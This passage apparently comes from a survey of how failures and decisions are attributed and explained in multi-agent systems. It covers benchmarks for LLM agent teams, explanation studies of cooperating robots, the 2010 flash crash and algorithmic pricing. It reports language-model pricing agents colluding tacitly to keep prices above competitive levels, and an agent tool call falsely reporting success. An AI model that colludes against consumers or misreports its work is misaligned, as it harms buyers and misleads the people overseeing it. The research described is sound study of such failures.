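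| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | Task, log and right answer | 53.2% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Task and log | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | Task and log | – | – | 52.7% |

Methods have clearly improved since 2025, but the ranking of the newer ones is less certain because they use different language models and one has access to the right answer. Deng and colleagues make a fairer comparison by running seven other methods with the same model. The best of the seven reached 43.5%, with 17 fewer correct logs than their own method. Liao and colleagues' method beat the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs, a difference of two logs.

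Using a newer language model alone changes little. With GLM-5.2, all-at-once prompting found the exact step in 17.9% of the 184 logs. It came within one step of the label in 46.7% of logs, against 57.1% for Deng and colleagues' method, and within three steps in 68.5%, against 71.7%. Much of the dependency graph's advantage therefore lies in choosing between neighbouring steps. This matters less to a developer who will read the surrounding messages anyway, but it does matter when neighbouring steps belong to different agents. The graph method named the right agent in 72.3% of logs, against 62.5% for all-at-once prompting.

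A method can also score higher by learning the labellers' habits. EMFA contains rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. These rules are sensible, but labellers with other conventions would label the same logs differently. Every research group also tests on the same 184 public logs, so researchers can easily tune a method to them without intending to.

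Deng and colleagues provide some evidence that does not depend on labels. They fed their diagnoses into a system that writes advice for an agent based on its past runs. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual analysis.

### Small graph networks

Running a large language model several times over a long log is slow. In *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) instead trained a graph neural network, which updates its description of each node by mixing in those of the nodes linked to it. Their network has only 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a language model.

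AFANet represents each message as a node linked to the messages just before and after it and to all other messages by the same agent. Each node starts with a numerical summary of the message's meaning and measures of how unusual the message is, such as how much its wording differs from the previous message or from the agent's other messages. After two rounds of mixing information between linked messages, the network combines each agent's messages and estimates whether that agent was at fault and what type of error it made, but not the step at which the error occurred.

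Once the graphs were prepared, AFANet processed all the Who&When logs in 0.37 seconds, while a seven-billion-parameter language model took 108 seconds. But AFANet named the right agent in only 37.9% of the logs, compared with about 24% for random choice and 53.1% for o3, a language model that read the logs directly. On Aegis, the collection of artificially produced errors on which it was trained, AFANet scored 74.2. Li and colleagues conclude that failure attribution does not need heavy language-model reasoning. That holds for errors like those in training, but AFANet did much worse on failures that arose naturally in other teams of agents.

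In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network that does identify steps. It passes information from an agent's steps to a description of the agent, and from there back to the steps. On TracerTraj, a collection labelled by an automated process, it found the agent in 81.0% of cases and the step in 63.3%. Because the collections differ, these figures cannot be ranked against the scores on Who&When.

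### Errors put in on purpose

Researchers can avoid some arguments about labels by inserting an error themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original benchmark, contains runs with an error injected at a known step. One language model found the exact step in 17.9% of the original logs by all-at-once prompting. The same model found it in 69.7% of 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, and Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3%.

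Some of this improvement may occur because injected errors are easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that can help predict the label, much as a change in writing style might. It also criticises the metric used with Aegis as too lenient. Researchers know what they changed when they inject an error, but a method that detects the change may not detect an agent's own mistakes.

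### Editing the run and executing it again

A label on a natural failure records an expert's judgment about a run that never took place. The log shows that the assistant left out *Demon Slayer*, but not whether the team would have succeeded if the assistant had included the film, because a later agent might have made another mistake. The methods above have the same limitation when they ask a language model whether a repair would have worked. In the removal experiments, language models were poor at predicting how a team would do without one of its agents.

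DoVer, a method by Ma and colleagues, tests whether a suspected mistake caused the failure. It first splits the failed run wherever the team made a new plan, because each attempt can fail for its own reason. For each attempt, a language model names a suspected step and agent and writes an edit to correct the mistake, changing either the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent. DoVer then restores everything up to that step, including the message history and the state of the browser, applies the edit and lets the team continue. If the team succeeds, the result supports the suspicion. If the team fails even though the agents carried out the edit faithfully, DoVer counts the suspicion as refuted.

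DoVer turned 18% of Magentic-One's failures on one set of tasks, and 28% on another, into successes. With a different agent framework and a set of mathematics problems, it recovered 49%. Depending on the tasks, it confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspicions and left the others undecided. DoVer can only change the orchestrator's messages. If the web agent has no way to search within a page, a clearer instruction to search will not help, and the fact that the task still fails gives little evidence about whether the suspicion was right.

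Ma and colleagues also found that different edits could each fix the same failed run. This supports, with experiments rather than expert votes, the view that there can be several defensible answers to which agent caused a failure. In the bridge trace, either correcting the year or making the Checker open the source would fix the run, so re-running it can't settle which agent to blame. That choice depends on the agents' duties, and is harder when the agents belong to different organisations.

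One successful re-run after an edit is weak evidence that the edited step caused the failure, because language-model agents behave differently each time. Suppose the bridge team runs 20 more times from step 2 without any edit and gives the right answer in 12 of them, because the Researcher usually reads the page correctly. If the team succeeds in 19 of 20 runs with the right year inserted, the correction has raised the success rate from 60% to 95%. The edit must also correct only the suspected mistake, because an instruction that mentions the answer or proposes a better plan could make a run succeed even if the suspected step was harmless.

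Chen and colleagues also let a language-model agent re-run parts of the TraceElephant traces before naming the step that caused the failure. Its accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. But they measured accuracy against the experts' labels, so if a re-run showed that a label was wrong, an answer based on that re-run would have been scored as an error.

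## Studies with people: do explanations of a group help?

Re-running a team can confirm a diagnosis, but researchers have to test people to find out whether anyone understood the diagnosis. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have done this in three papers about robots that learned to work together by trial and error.

### Turning a team's behaviour into a graph

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) use a rescue mission on a small grid. One flying robot and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. Rescuing the victim requires the flying robot and a ground robot, and removing the obstacle requires both ground robots.

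The method runs the trained team many times and describes each robot's situation with six yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has detected the victim. Each combination of facts across the team becomes a node in a graph, and the arrows show how often the team moved from one node to another. Even for this small mission, the graph has 63 nodes and 577 arrows, too many for a person to read.

The method therefore draws a chart of the most probable path through the graph, with a row for each robot and a column for each point where the team finishes a task. In the example, the flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the flying robot puts out the fire. Even the most probable path may be rare. In a mission with four robots, it passed through 23 nodes. If each of the 22 moves had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole path in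 about 10% of runs.

The method also answers three kinds of question:

- "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?" The method separates the nodes where this happens from the others and finds the shortest rule that distinguishes them.
- "Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle?" It compares the present situation with those in which they do.
- "What does the flying robot do when it detects the victim?" It gives the most frequent relevant action.

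The shortest rule can include coincidental conditions. In one unfiltered answer, the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire. Boggess and colleagues therefore specify which robots and facts matter for each task. This filter removes the condition about the fire and adds the ground robot needed for the rescue. With the filter, the researchers supply part of the explanation, much as researchers supply the list of possible causes for CEMA.

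Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer questions about sequences of tasks. For example, a person might ask why two robots don't remove the obstacle before one of them fights the fire alone. The software checks whether the graph contains any path that satisfies

probability > 0 of [ eventually (task 1, and after it eventually (task 2, and so on)) ]

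If there is no such path, the team may not have behaved that way yet, so the method runs the team again from the points where the proposed sequence got furthest. If it still finds no path, it explains why the first impossible task fails, corrects that part of the proposal, and repeats the process until the sequence works.

The resulting answers use "cannot" and "must", which are stronger than the evidence allows. If the team always puts out the fire first only because it happened to learn that order, the method's answer will still be that the fire must be put out first. That answer correctly predicts the team's behavior, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to retrain the team.

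### Better predictions, mixed ratings

In the 2022 study, 116 people answered multiple-choice questions about search-and-rescue robots. The published sample questions show three robots. Each participant used both the chart and an animation of the same path, and both filtered and unfiltered answers.

People got 5.2 of 6 questions right with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. The improvement is large, but the comparison is weak because people given the unfiltered answers may have done no better than guessing. The sample questions offer yes or no for "when" and "why not", and five actions for "what". If all the questions had this format, guessing would give 2.4 correct answers on average.

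In the 2023 study, 88 people saw a plan that the robots could carry out and an alternative that the robots could not. After reading why the alternative failed, the participants judged a third plan. In the published example, the alternative fails because the robots must deal with the fire before the obstacle and because robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. The third plan begins with the fire but has robot I rescue the victim alone, so it fails too.

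The comparison method, which the researchers adapted from work on single agents, gave only the first reason, so the third plan looked possible. People got 3.1 of 4 questions right with the full explanations and 0.6 with the partial ones. Choosing yes or no at random would give 2, so the partial explanations either misled people or led them to choose "not sure", which can happen even when every statement in an explanation is true.

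In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) study robots that see only nearby squares and have no shared clock. If robots 2 and 4 do task C together after task A, while another robot does task B, the records may not show whether B came before C. The diagram then leaves B and C unconnected, and the written explanation is that B "may" need to come first. In the study of these written explanations, people predicted what four robots with four tasks would do.

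| Study | People | Explanation | Comparison | Correct answers | Ratings that rose, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 116 | Chart | Animation | 1.8 v 0.9 of 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 116 | Filtered answers | Unfiltered answers | 5.2 v 2.3 of 6 | 7 |
| 2023 | 88 | Every reason a plan fails | First reason only | 3.1 v 0.6 of 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | 20 | Diagram of the team's tasks | Separate graph for each robot | 4.25 v 3.1 of 6 | 1 |
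| 2025 | 21 | Answers that include "may" | Merged answers about single robots | More on all three kinds of question | 7 |

The seven ratings covered understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, usefulness for answering the questions, and how well the explanation showed the robots' reliability and trustworthiness. These ratings did not reliably follow people's scores on the questions. The chart doubled the number of correct answers, but only its completeness rating was significantly higher than the animation's. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed watching the robots move. In the 2025 diagram study, people learned their scores before giving their ratings, and again only the completeness rating rose.

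The 2023 ratings show why satisfaction cannot replace a test. People did not rate the partial explanations as significantly less complete than the full ones. The researchers point out that people did not know how many reasons there were, so they could not tell that one was missing.

### Longer explanations for larger teams

None of these studies compared teams of different sizes. Boggess and colleagues calculated explanations for up to 19 robots, but producing an explanation in seconds does not mean a person can use it.

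The length of the explanations gives some idea of what would happen. In the 2022 search-and-rescue missions, the filtered answer to a "when" question had 4 conditions with three robots, 6 with four and 10 with five. In a food-collecting game, the answer had 2 conditions whether there were two, four or nine robots. Length therefore seems to depend on how many robots matter to a task rather than on the total number.

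Uncertainty can make explanations even longer. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the 2025 method answered a "when" question with 153 conditions, all marked as uncertain, meaning that each may or may not be required. This reflects the uncertainty accurately, but a list that long is of little use.

A study could vary the size of the team separately from the number of robots that matter to each question. It should also test people who get no explanation. As teams grow, explanations might help more even if people's scores fall, because scores may fall faster without them.

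### Finding faults in teams of language models

The makers of language-model teams usually want people to find a fault rather than predict the next action. The right answer is harder to establish for a fault, as the disagreements between expert labellers showed. *DiLLS* (2026), which presents a tool that summarises a team's behaviour in layers, asked people to identify failures, find evidence for them and suggest improvements. The participants did not try out the improvements. The paper acknowledges that a ground truth is hard to provide because a diagnosis depends on each person's experience and opinions.

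*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer return to an earlier message in a run and edit it. Six people first summarised the errors in two failed runs by a team of five agents. In the main study, people received a summary of the errors in one of these runs and then spent 30 minutes debugging it. The study shows how developers use the tool, but not whether it helps them find errors they haven't been told about.

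Participants in the *XAgen* study valued its language-model judge for quickly pointing to the agent responsible for an error. Language models often blame the wrong agent or step, so the participants' approval should be checked against cases where the error is known.

*AgentStepper* (2026) includes such a check for agents that write software, counting how many people find a known bug with and without a debugger. In one case, a tool call reports success although the agent's change never reached the code. The debugger displays the actual changes, so a user can see the mismatch. Only five people used the debugger for the bug-finding tasks. In a separate test of how well people understood an agent's run, those who knew language-model agents generally scored higher. With such small groups, a difference in experience could look like an effect of the debugger.

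When people work alongside agents, researchers can also measure how well the work goes. Gyevnar and Towers propose counting how often agents miscommunicate, attempt the same part of a task or block one another. A useful explanation should reduce these problems, whether or not people like the explanation.

### CEMA's explanations and human ones

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two surveys to see how people respond to CEMA's explanations of driving. In the first, 54 people in the United States each watched short animations of seven scenes. They described what the self-driving car did, why, how the scene had influenced it, and what change would make it act differently. The researchers released 1,308 of these explanations, covering 14 scenes, as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). Each explanation has at least five annotations about its causal content and trustworthiness.

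For the second survey, Gyevnar and colleagues selected 25 of the best human explanations for each of CEMA's four scenes, corrected obvious typing errors and mixed them with five from CEMA. Then 200 people each watched two scenes and rated ten explanations per scene from 1 to 5 for how well they explained the car's actions. Half the people saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew they came from the car.

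The table gives the average ratings implied by the published statistical model, for people with no experience of automated driving.

| | CEMA | Human |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No explanations in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

According to the written account of the results, CEMA did better when its explanations were not in bold, which contradicts these figures. If the figures are right, CEMA's explanations were rated as highly as the selected human ones when people judged the text alone, and slightly higher when people knew that the car had produced them. Either way, the ratings are close. This is a good result for readability, but the human writers had seen only an animation and did not know how the car's planner worked, so matching their ratings is no evidence that CEMA found the planner's real reasons.

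The researchers measured trust with nine questions about self-driving cars in general. Half of the people answered before reading any explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale among those who answered afterwards. The largest difference was in agreement that self-driving cars' decisions are predictable, which was 3.10 before and 3.33 after, while agreement that the cars are reliable was nearly the same, at 2.30 and 2.32.

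Even this small rise is uncertain. The statistical model treats one person's nine answers as if they came from nine different people. If those answers typically correlate at 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.11, as large as the effect, instead of 0.05. The second group had also watched the animations and read human explanations, so the rise may not be due to CEMA.

Several people said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously. Someone could fully understand why it pulls out without waiting and therefore trust it less.

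### Why higher trust does not show that an explanation is correct

Trust can rise because an explanation has a form that people like. In a study of how people attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles, Gyevnar and colleagues found that people rated explanations higher for quality and trust when the explanations seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. This held for the quality ratings even when the writer had been asked for causes instead of goals. A developer could therefore raise ratings by adding a plausible goal, whether or not it affected the car's decision.

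In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) call the missing property veracity, meaning that an explanation must correspond to the system's actual reasoning. They warn that an invented explanation can be worse than none because it can mislead. They suggest testing for veracity by varying the stated reason in hypothetical scenes, as in the example of the car and the fallen tree.

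A study of well-placed trust would need scenes where the car is wrong. In each scene, people would decide whether to let the car continue or to take over, and the researchers would compare each decision with the safe one. The figures below are invented.

| | Let the car continue when it is right | Let the car continue when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
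| Explanation A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Explanation B | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Explanation A increases trust more than explanation B does when the car is right, but it increases trust just as much when the car is wrong. Explanation B helps people tell the two cases apart, yet A would score higher on a questionnaire about trust.

The study should also give some people false explanations that match the true ones in length and style. If trust rises equally after true and false explanations, the rise comes from receiving an explanation, not from its content.

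### Explaining one decision to several people

The person receiving an explanation may be someone whose interests the system had to balance against other people's. In one example from *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019), Bob and Alice share a taxi, and Bob wants to know why it drops Alice off first. The system could tell him that her stop adds 5 minutes to his trip, while dropping him first would add 15 to hers. It could say that she teaches at 8 am and would be late, but this reveals her job and schedule. It could also say that sharing saves him $10, which is true but does not explain the order of the stops.

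Kraus and colleagues propose using machine learning to choose the explanation that will most increase a person's satisfaction. They assume every statement will be true, and they list truthfulness and the concealment of information as ethical issues. Requiring statements to be true is not enough, as the $10 saving shows, because a system that aims for satisfaction may choose a pleasant fact over the actual reason.

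Sometimes a system cannot give the actual reason without exposing somebody. In another example from Kraus and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have to teach for four hours in the same room. Alice can teach from 8 am but not after 2 pm, and Bob can teach only between 9 am and 4 pm. Together they need all eight hours from 8 to 4, so Bob must teach from 2 to 4, although he would rather finish at 3. If the system tells him that another teacher is unavailable after 2, he knows it means Alice. The two-bidder auction had the same problem. A larger staff would make it easier to hide who caused a constraint, but they note that it would also add information irrelevant to Bob.

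Even if all their preferences were known, the teachers could disagree about what is fair. The system assigns Alice 8 to 12 and Bob 12 to 4. Neither wants to start before 10, so Alice has two unwanted hours. Bob has one. If Bob took 9 to 10 and Alice took 12 to 1, Bob would have two unwanted hours and Alice one, though both would have gaps in their day. Each timetable has three unwanted hours in total. The teachers' availability explains why one of them must have two unwanted hours, but not why it should be Alice.

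### When explanations reduce complaints

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that explains a group decision by showing how much the group would lose under a different one. Suppose Alice asks why a shared store has no room for her bed. The method adds a rule that her bed must go in, solves the problem again, and compares the two results. In the paper's example, Alice's bed, which she values at 2, would replace Bob's, which he values at 4. A short explanation gives only the group's loss of 2, and a full one also names Bob and his bed.

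The researchers tested this on 207 computer science students, who each received a poor result in two or three of four tasks: storage, work allocation, wedding seating and delivery routes. Some received only an apology: "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated." The table shows the storage results on five-point scales. Before any explanation, satisfaction with the decision averaged 1.52 and the wish to complain averaged 4.32.

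| Explanation | Satisfaction with the decision | Wish to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 1.58 | 4.11 |
| Group's loss only | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| Full explanation | 2.77 | 2.97 |

The apology had little effect, so the content of the explanations mattered. But the decision stayed the same, and fewer complaints are good only if the complaints would have been unjustified. A follow-up could include some mistaken allocations, which a helpful explanation should make people more likely to complain about.

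Hiding other people's losses lowered students' ratings only slightly in the simpler tasks. They rated the full explanation at 3.17 and the short one at 2.95 for storage, and at 3.00 and 2.92 for work allocation. The gap was larger for wedding seating (3.23 against 2.41) and delivery routes (3.63 against 2.87). Zehtabi and colleagues also cite research from 2023 in which people preferred explanations that contained only public information. A study of this trade-off between detail and privacy should ask both Alice, who receives the explanation, and Bob, whose preferences it contains.

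Both versions of the explanation also assume that the group should maximise the total value of what it stores. Alice may think that everyone deserves to store something, and pointing to a loss of 2 units does not address that objection. The researchers' first description of the storage problem included a term that favours whoever has the fewest items in the store, but the version they tested left it out. If the explanation stated this choice, Alice could dispute it.

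## Deployed systems: explaining events that cannot be re-run

After an accident in a live system, investigators cannot rerun the event without one participant to see how the others would have behaved. They can only study the records, compare the event with other days or places, or build a simulation. Financial markets and retail pricing show how much these methods can explain, because competing firms' programs have reacted to one another there for years.

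### One large sale

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their findings in September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the central passage. According to that passage, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6. The E-mini is an electronically traded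 contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, absorbed some of the contracts at first. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these traders then began to buy and resell the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied and began to recover.

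The 9% rule allowed the programs to increase one another's trading. If traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If the traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the algorithm tries to sell 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived.

### Trades by 15,000 accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues analysed every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using data that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified 16 high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the three days before the crash. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower intermediaries, which the researchers called market makers, never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

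Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the second-by-second relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change when prices fell. They don't draw a causal conclusion from this relationship, because holdings and prices influence each other. The traders may still have contributed to the crash, because an unchanged policy can have a new effect in a new situation. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell further.

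Their analysis fits the regulators' account but is not independent support for it, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the same research.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao's program kept large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly anyone could accept them.

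The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes the court order that ended the civil case. On 6 May, the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times but traded only 81 contracts. Its orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. The court found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

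His criminal case established less about the crash. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted extensive spoofing on 6 May, but the admitted facts do not mention the crash, and the spoofing offence to which he pleaded guilty took place in 2014. He received a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

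Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested the accusation with records of the orders waiting in the market as well as the trades. Over 34 days, they measured how prices moved after sell orders built up at various distances from the current price. An extra 2,400 contracts at the distances Sarao typically used was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. The relationship was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, which could happen if Sarao was simply active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

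Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao's orders are highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' original account fits the data. Their estimate is strong evidence about ordinary conditions but weaker evidence about a market already running out of buyers, where the same orders might have had a much larger effect. The tests also followed prices for only five seconds or about two minutes, while Sarao's program ran for more than four hours that day. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other programs could have looked for such imbalances and helped to drive slower traders out of the market, and that nobody can disprove this afterwards.

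### Why the investigators named different causes

The investigators had different data. Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades, so they saw almost none of Sarao's activity, and no analysis of their records could have pointed to him.

They also asked different questions, and each question favours a different cause. The regulators wanted to know what had set off the fall, Kirilenko and colleagues studied how intermediaries behave under pressure, and the authorities in Sarao's case asked whether illegal orders had distorted the market. The large sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year, whereas Sarao had used the same program on 27 April, 4 May and 5 May without a crash. Someone looking for what was different about 6 May will therefore name the sale, while someone looking for a broken rule will name the spoofing.

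The regulators' choice was disputable too. Fortune (2016) reports wide criticism of their focus on the sale, including from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. What counts as the cause also depends on what the sale is compared with. If the alternative is no sale at all, the cause is the sale itself. But WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* mentions that the company could also have sold the contracts as one block or had a person manage the sale. Compared with those alternatives, the cause is the way the algorithm carried out the sale.

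Aldrich and colleagues suggest delayed trade reports as another possible cause. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive late just as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, or the rush of trading may have caused the delay.

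If someone could re-run the afternoon, with every program and person free to react, several of these disagreements would have an answer.

| Change in the re-run | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Leave out the large sale | Whether the crash needed it |
| Leave out Sarao's orders | Whether they made a difference |
| Leave out both | Whether either one would have been enough |
| Make the sale stop after a 2% fall | Whether its size or its lack of a price limit mattered |
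| Deliver all trade reports on time | Whether the delay was a cause or a symptom |
| Skip the five-second pause | Whether the pause brought the recovery |

Each change would need many runs, because chance also affects when orders arrive. Deleting Sarao's orders from the recording and replaying the rest would not work, because the other traders' orders would not change in response. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have neither the specifications of the trading programs nor any way to replicate the human traders' strategies. They built a small simulation in which a large sale can produce a flash crash, but say it isn't the only possible explanation. Like the simulated crashes in the removal experiments, their simulation shows how a crash can happen but doesn't establish how this one happened.

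Re-running the crash would not settle who deserves blame for it. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if it would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Chockler and Halpern's distinction between responsibility and blame applies here, because blame depends on what a person could have known beforehand.

### Forcing a simulated seller to cut its price

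Suppose two shops let programs set their prices, and both prices stay high. Perhaps neither program has learned that a price cut would be profitable, or perhaps a cut would be unprofitable because the other program would respond with its own. The price records look the same in both cases.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) separated the two explanations in a simulation. Its sellers used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action tends to earn in each situation. In the main experiment, two sellers each chose from 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations. They learned to charge more than the competitive price.

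The researchers knew what each program would do in all 225 situations, but this did not give them an explanation, because the policies were complicated and differed between sessions, and averaging them hid the important patterns. So they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period and then return to its learned policy, while the other seller followed its own learned policy throughout.

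The other seller retaliated, and when both had been charging 1.78, it cut its price by about 13%, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases the retaliation ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced seller earned less overall than it would have without the cut. The threat of a costly price war therefore kept prices high.

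Two other results support this. After a small forced price cut, both sellers set even lower prices in the next period, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to their usual level. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so the programs could not respond to a cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

### German fuel stations before and after

Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to competition. They did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

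Stations also choose whether to adopt pricing software. If owners tend to buy it when local competition is already changing, margins may change after adoption for reasons unrelated to the software. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at company headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A brand-wide decision depends less on conditions around any one station, although it could coincide with other changes in the brand's pricing.

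According to a 2020 version of the study, margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. This is good evidence that the software affected competition. If it had only helped each owner predict demand, stations with no competitors should also have gained.

The pattern fits retaliation, but it would also appear if neither program had learned that price cuts would be profitable. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, write only that adoption "may have softened competition". A station owner could help distinguish between these explanations by forcing price cuts on randomly chosen days. The test would cost money, and the competitor's program might learn from the early cuts and respond differently to later ones.

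Unlike the simulation, the fuel study examined stations with real customers, whose owners put their own profits at risk. Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them, so the simulation left it unclear whether firms would use anything similar. The German data show that margins rose in an actual market, but they cannot show how the programs would have responded to a price cut that never happened.

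### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the pricing experiment with language models, which need no special training. Two agents each received plain instructions to maximise long-term profit. They could see both prices but not send messages, and nothing in the instructions suggested colluding. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The 2026 version of the paper reports the same result for GPT-5.2.

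A small change in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the agents' behavior. Agents repeatedly told to focus on long-term profit set higher prices than agents told that a lower price could increase sales. They also earned profits close to those of a monopoly and wrote more about avoiding price wars.

To test whether that reasoning affected the prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier moment and replaced an agent's recent reasoning with text from other sessions about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it did without the replacement. Inserting text about undercutting the competitor lowered prices. So the written reasoning influenced the agents' actions, unlike much of the text from the driving model AutoVLA. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original high price came from concern about price wars, because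 factors the agents did not write down may also have affected their prices.

Fish and colleagues note that the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. If one of these companies had saved the model version, the instructions and everything the agent had read, an investigator could re-run a single pricing decision with different reasoning, but could not restore the customers and competitors as they were at the time.

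### What operators can see

Language-model teams in use today are often simpler than those in research. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, drew on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. It found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose. The main exception is coding tools, where one agent may start several others to work on parts of a task.

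Companies mostly use agents internally for work that a person can review or a program can test, so diagnosis can start from a rejected document or a failed test. Agents that deal with customers have narrower duties. One agent may pass a customer's question to a specialist agent, usually with the whole original request, and often only one agent is active at a time. Attribution is manageable here because the designers have removed most of the interaction. An operator can check whether the question went to the right specialist and whether the answer matches the documents that the specialist retrieved.

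Events are harder to explain when agents affect each other without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues report that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Suppose one agent enters the wrong date in a shared calendar on Monday, and another books a room for that date on Tuesday. The second agent's trace shows that it read the calendar correctly, and the first agent's trace ends with a successful edit. To connect the two traces, the operator needs a history of the calendar that records which agent made each change.

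Even a complete list of messages can leave out what an agent read, as in the failure records that contained only outputs. It may not preserve the exact model version or the earlier content of a web page that has since changed. It can also omit actions that an agent prepared and then cancelled, as the trading records omitted Sarao's cancelled orders.

Logs also need to distinguish between copies of an agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in one specification can appear in every copy made from it. If fifty copies make the same mistake, one finding about their shared instructions will be more useful to a developer than fifty separate findings of fault.

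### When the agents belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues extend attribution beyond the agents to the people or organisations they act for, and distinguish three settings by the rules that all the interacting agents share. The first two columns of the table below summarise their framework, and the third follows from who controls the agents.

| Setting | Shared rules | What an investigator can re-run |
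|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | Set by that organisation | The whole team, but not the outside world |
| Several organisations share a platform | Agreed among them or set by a mediator | Their own agents, and others if the rules allow it |
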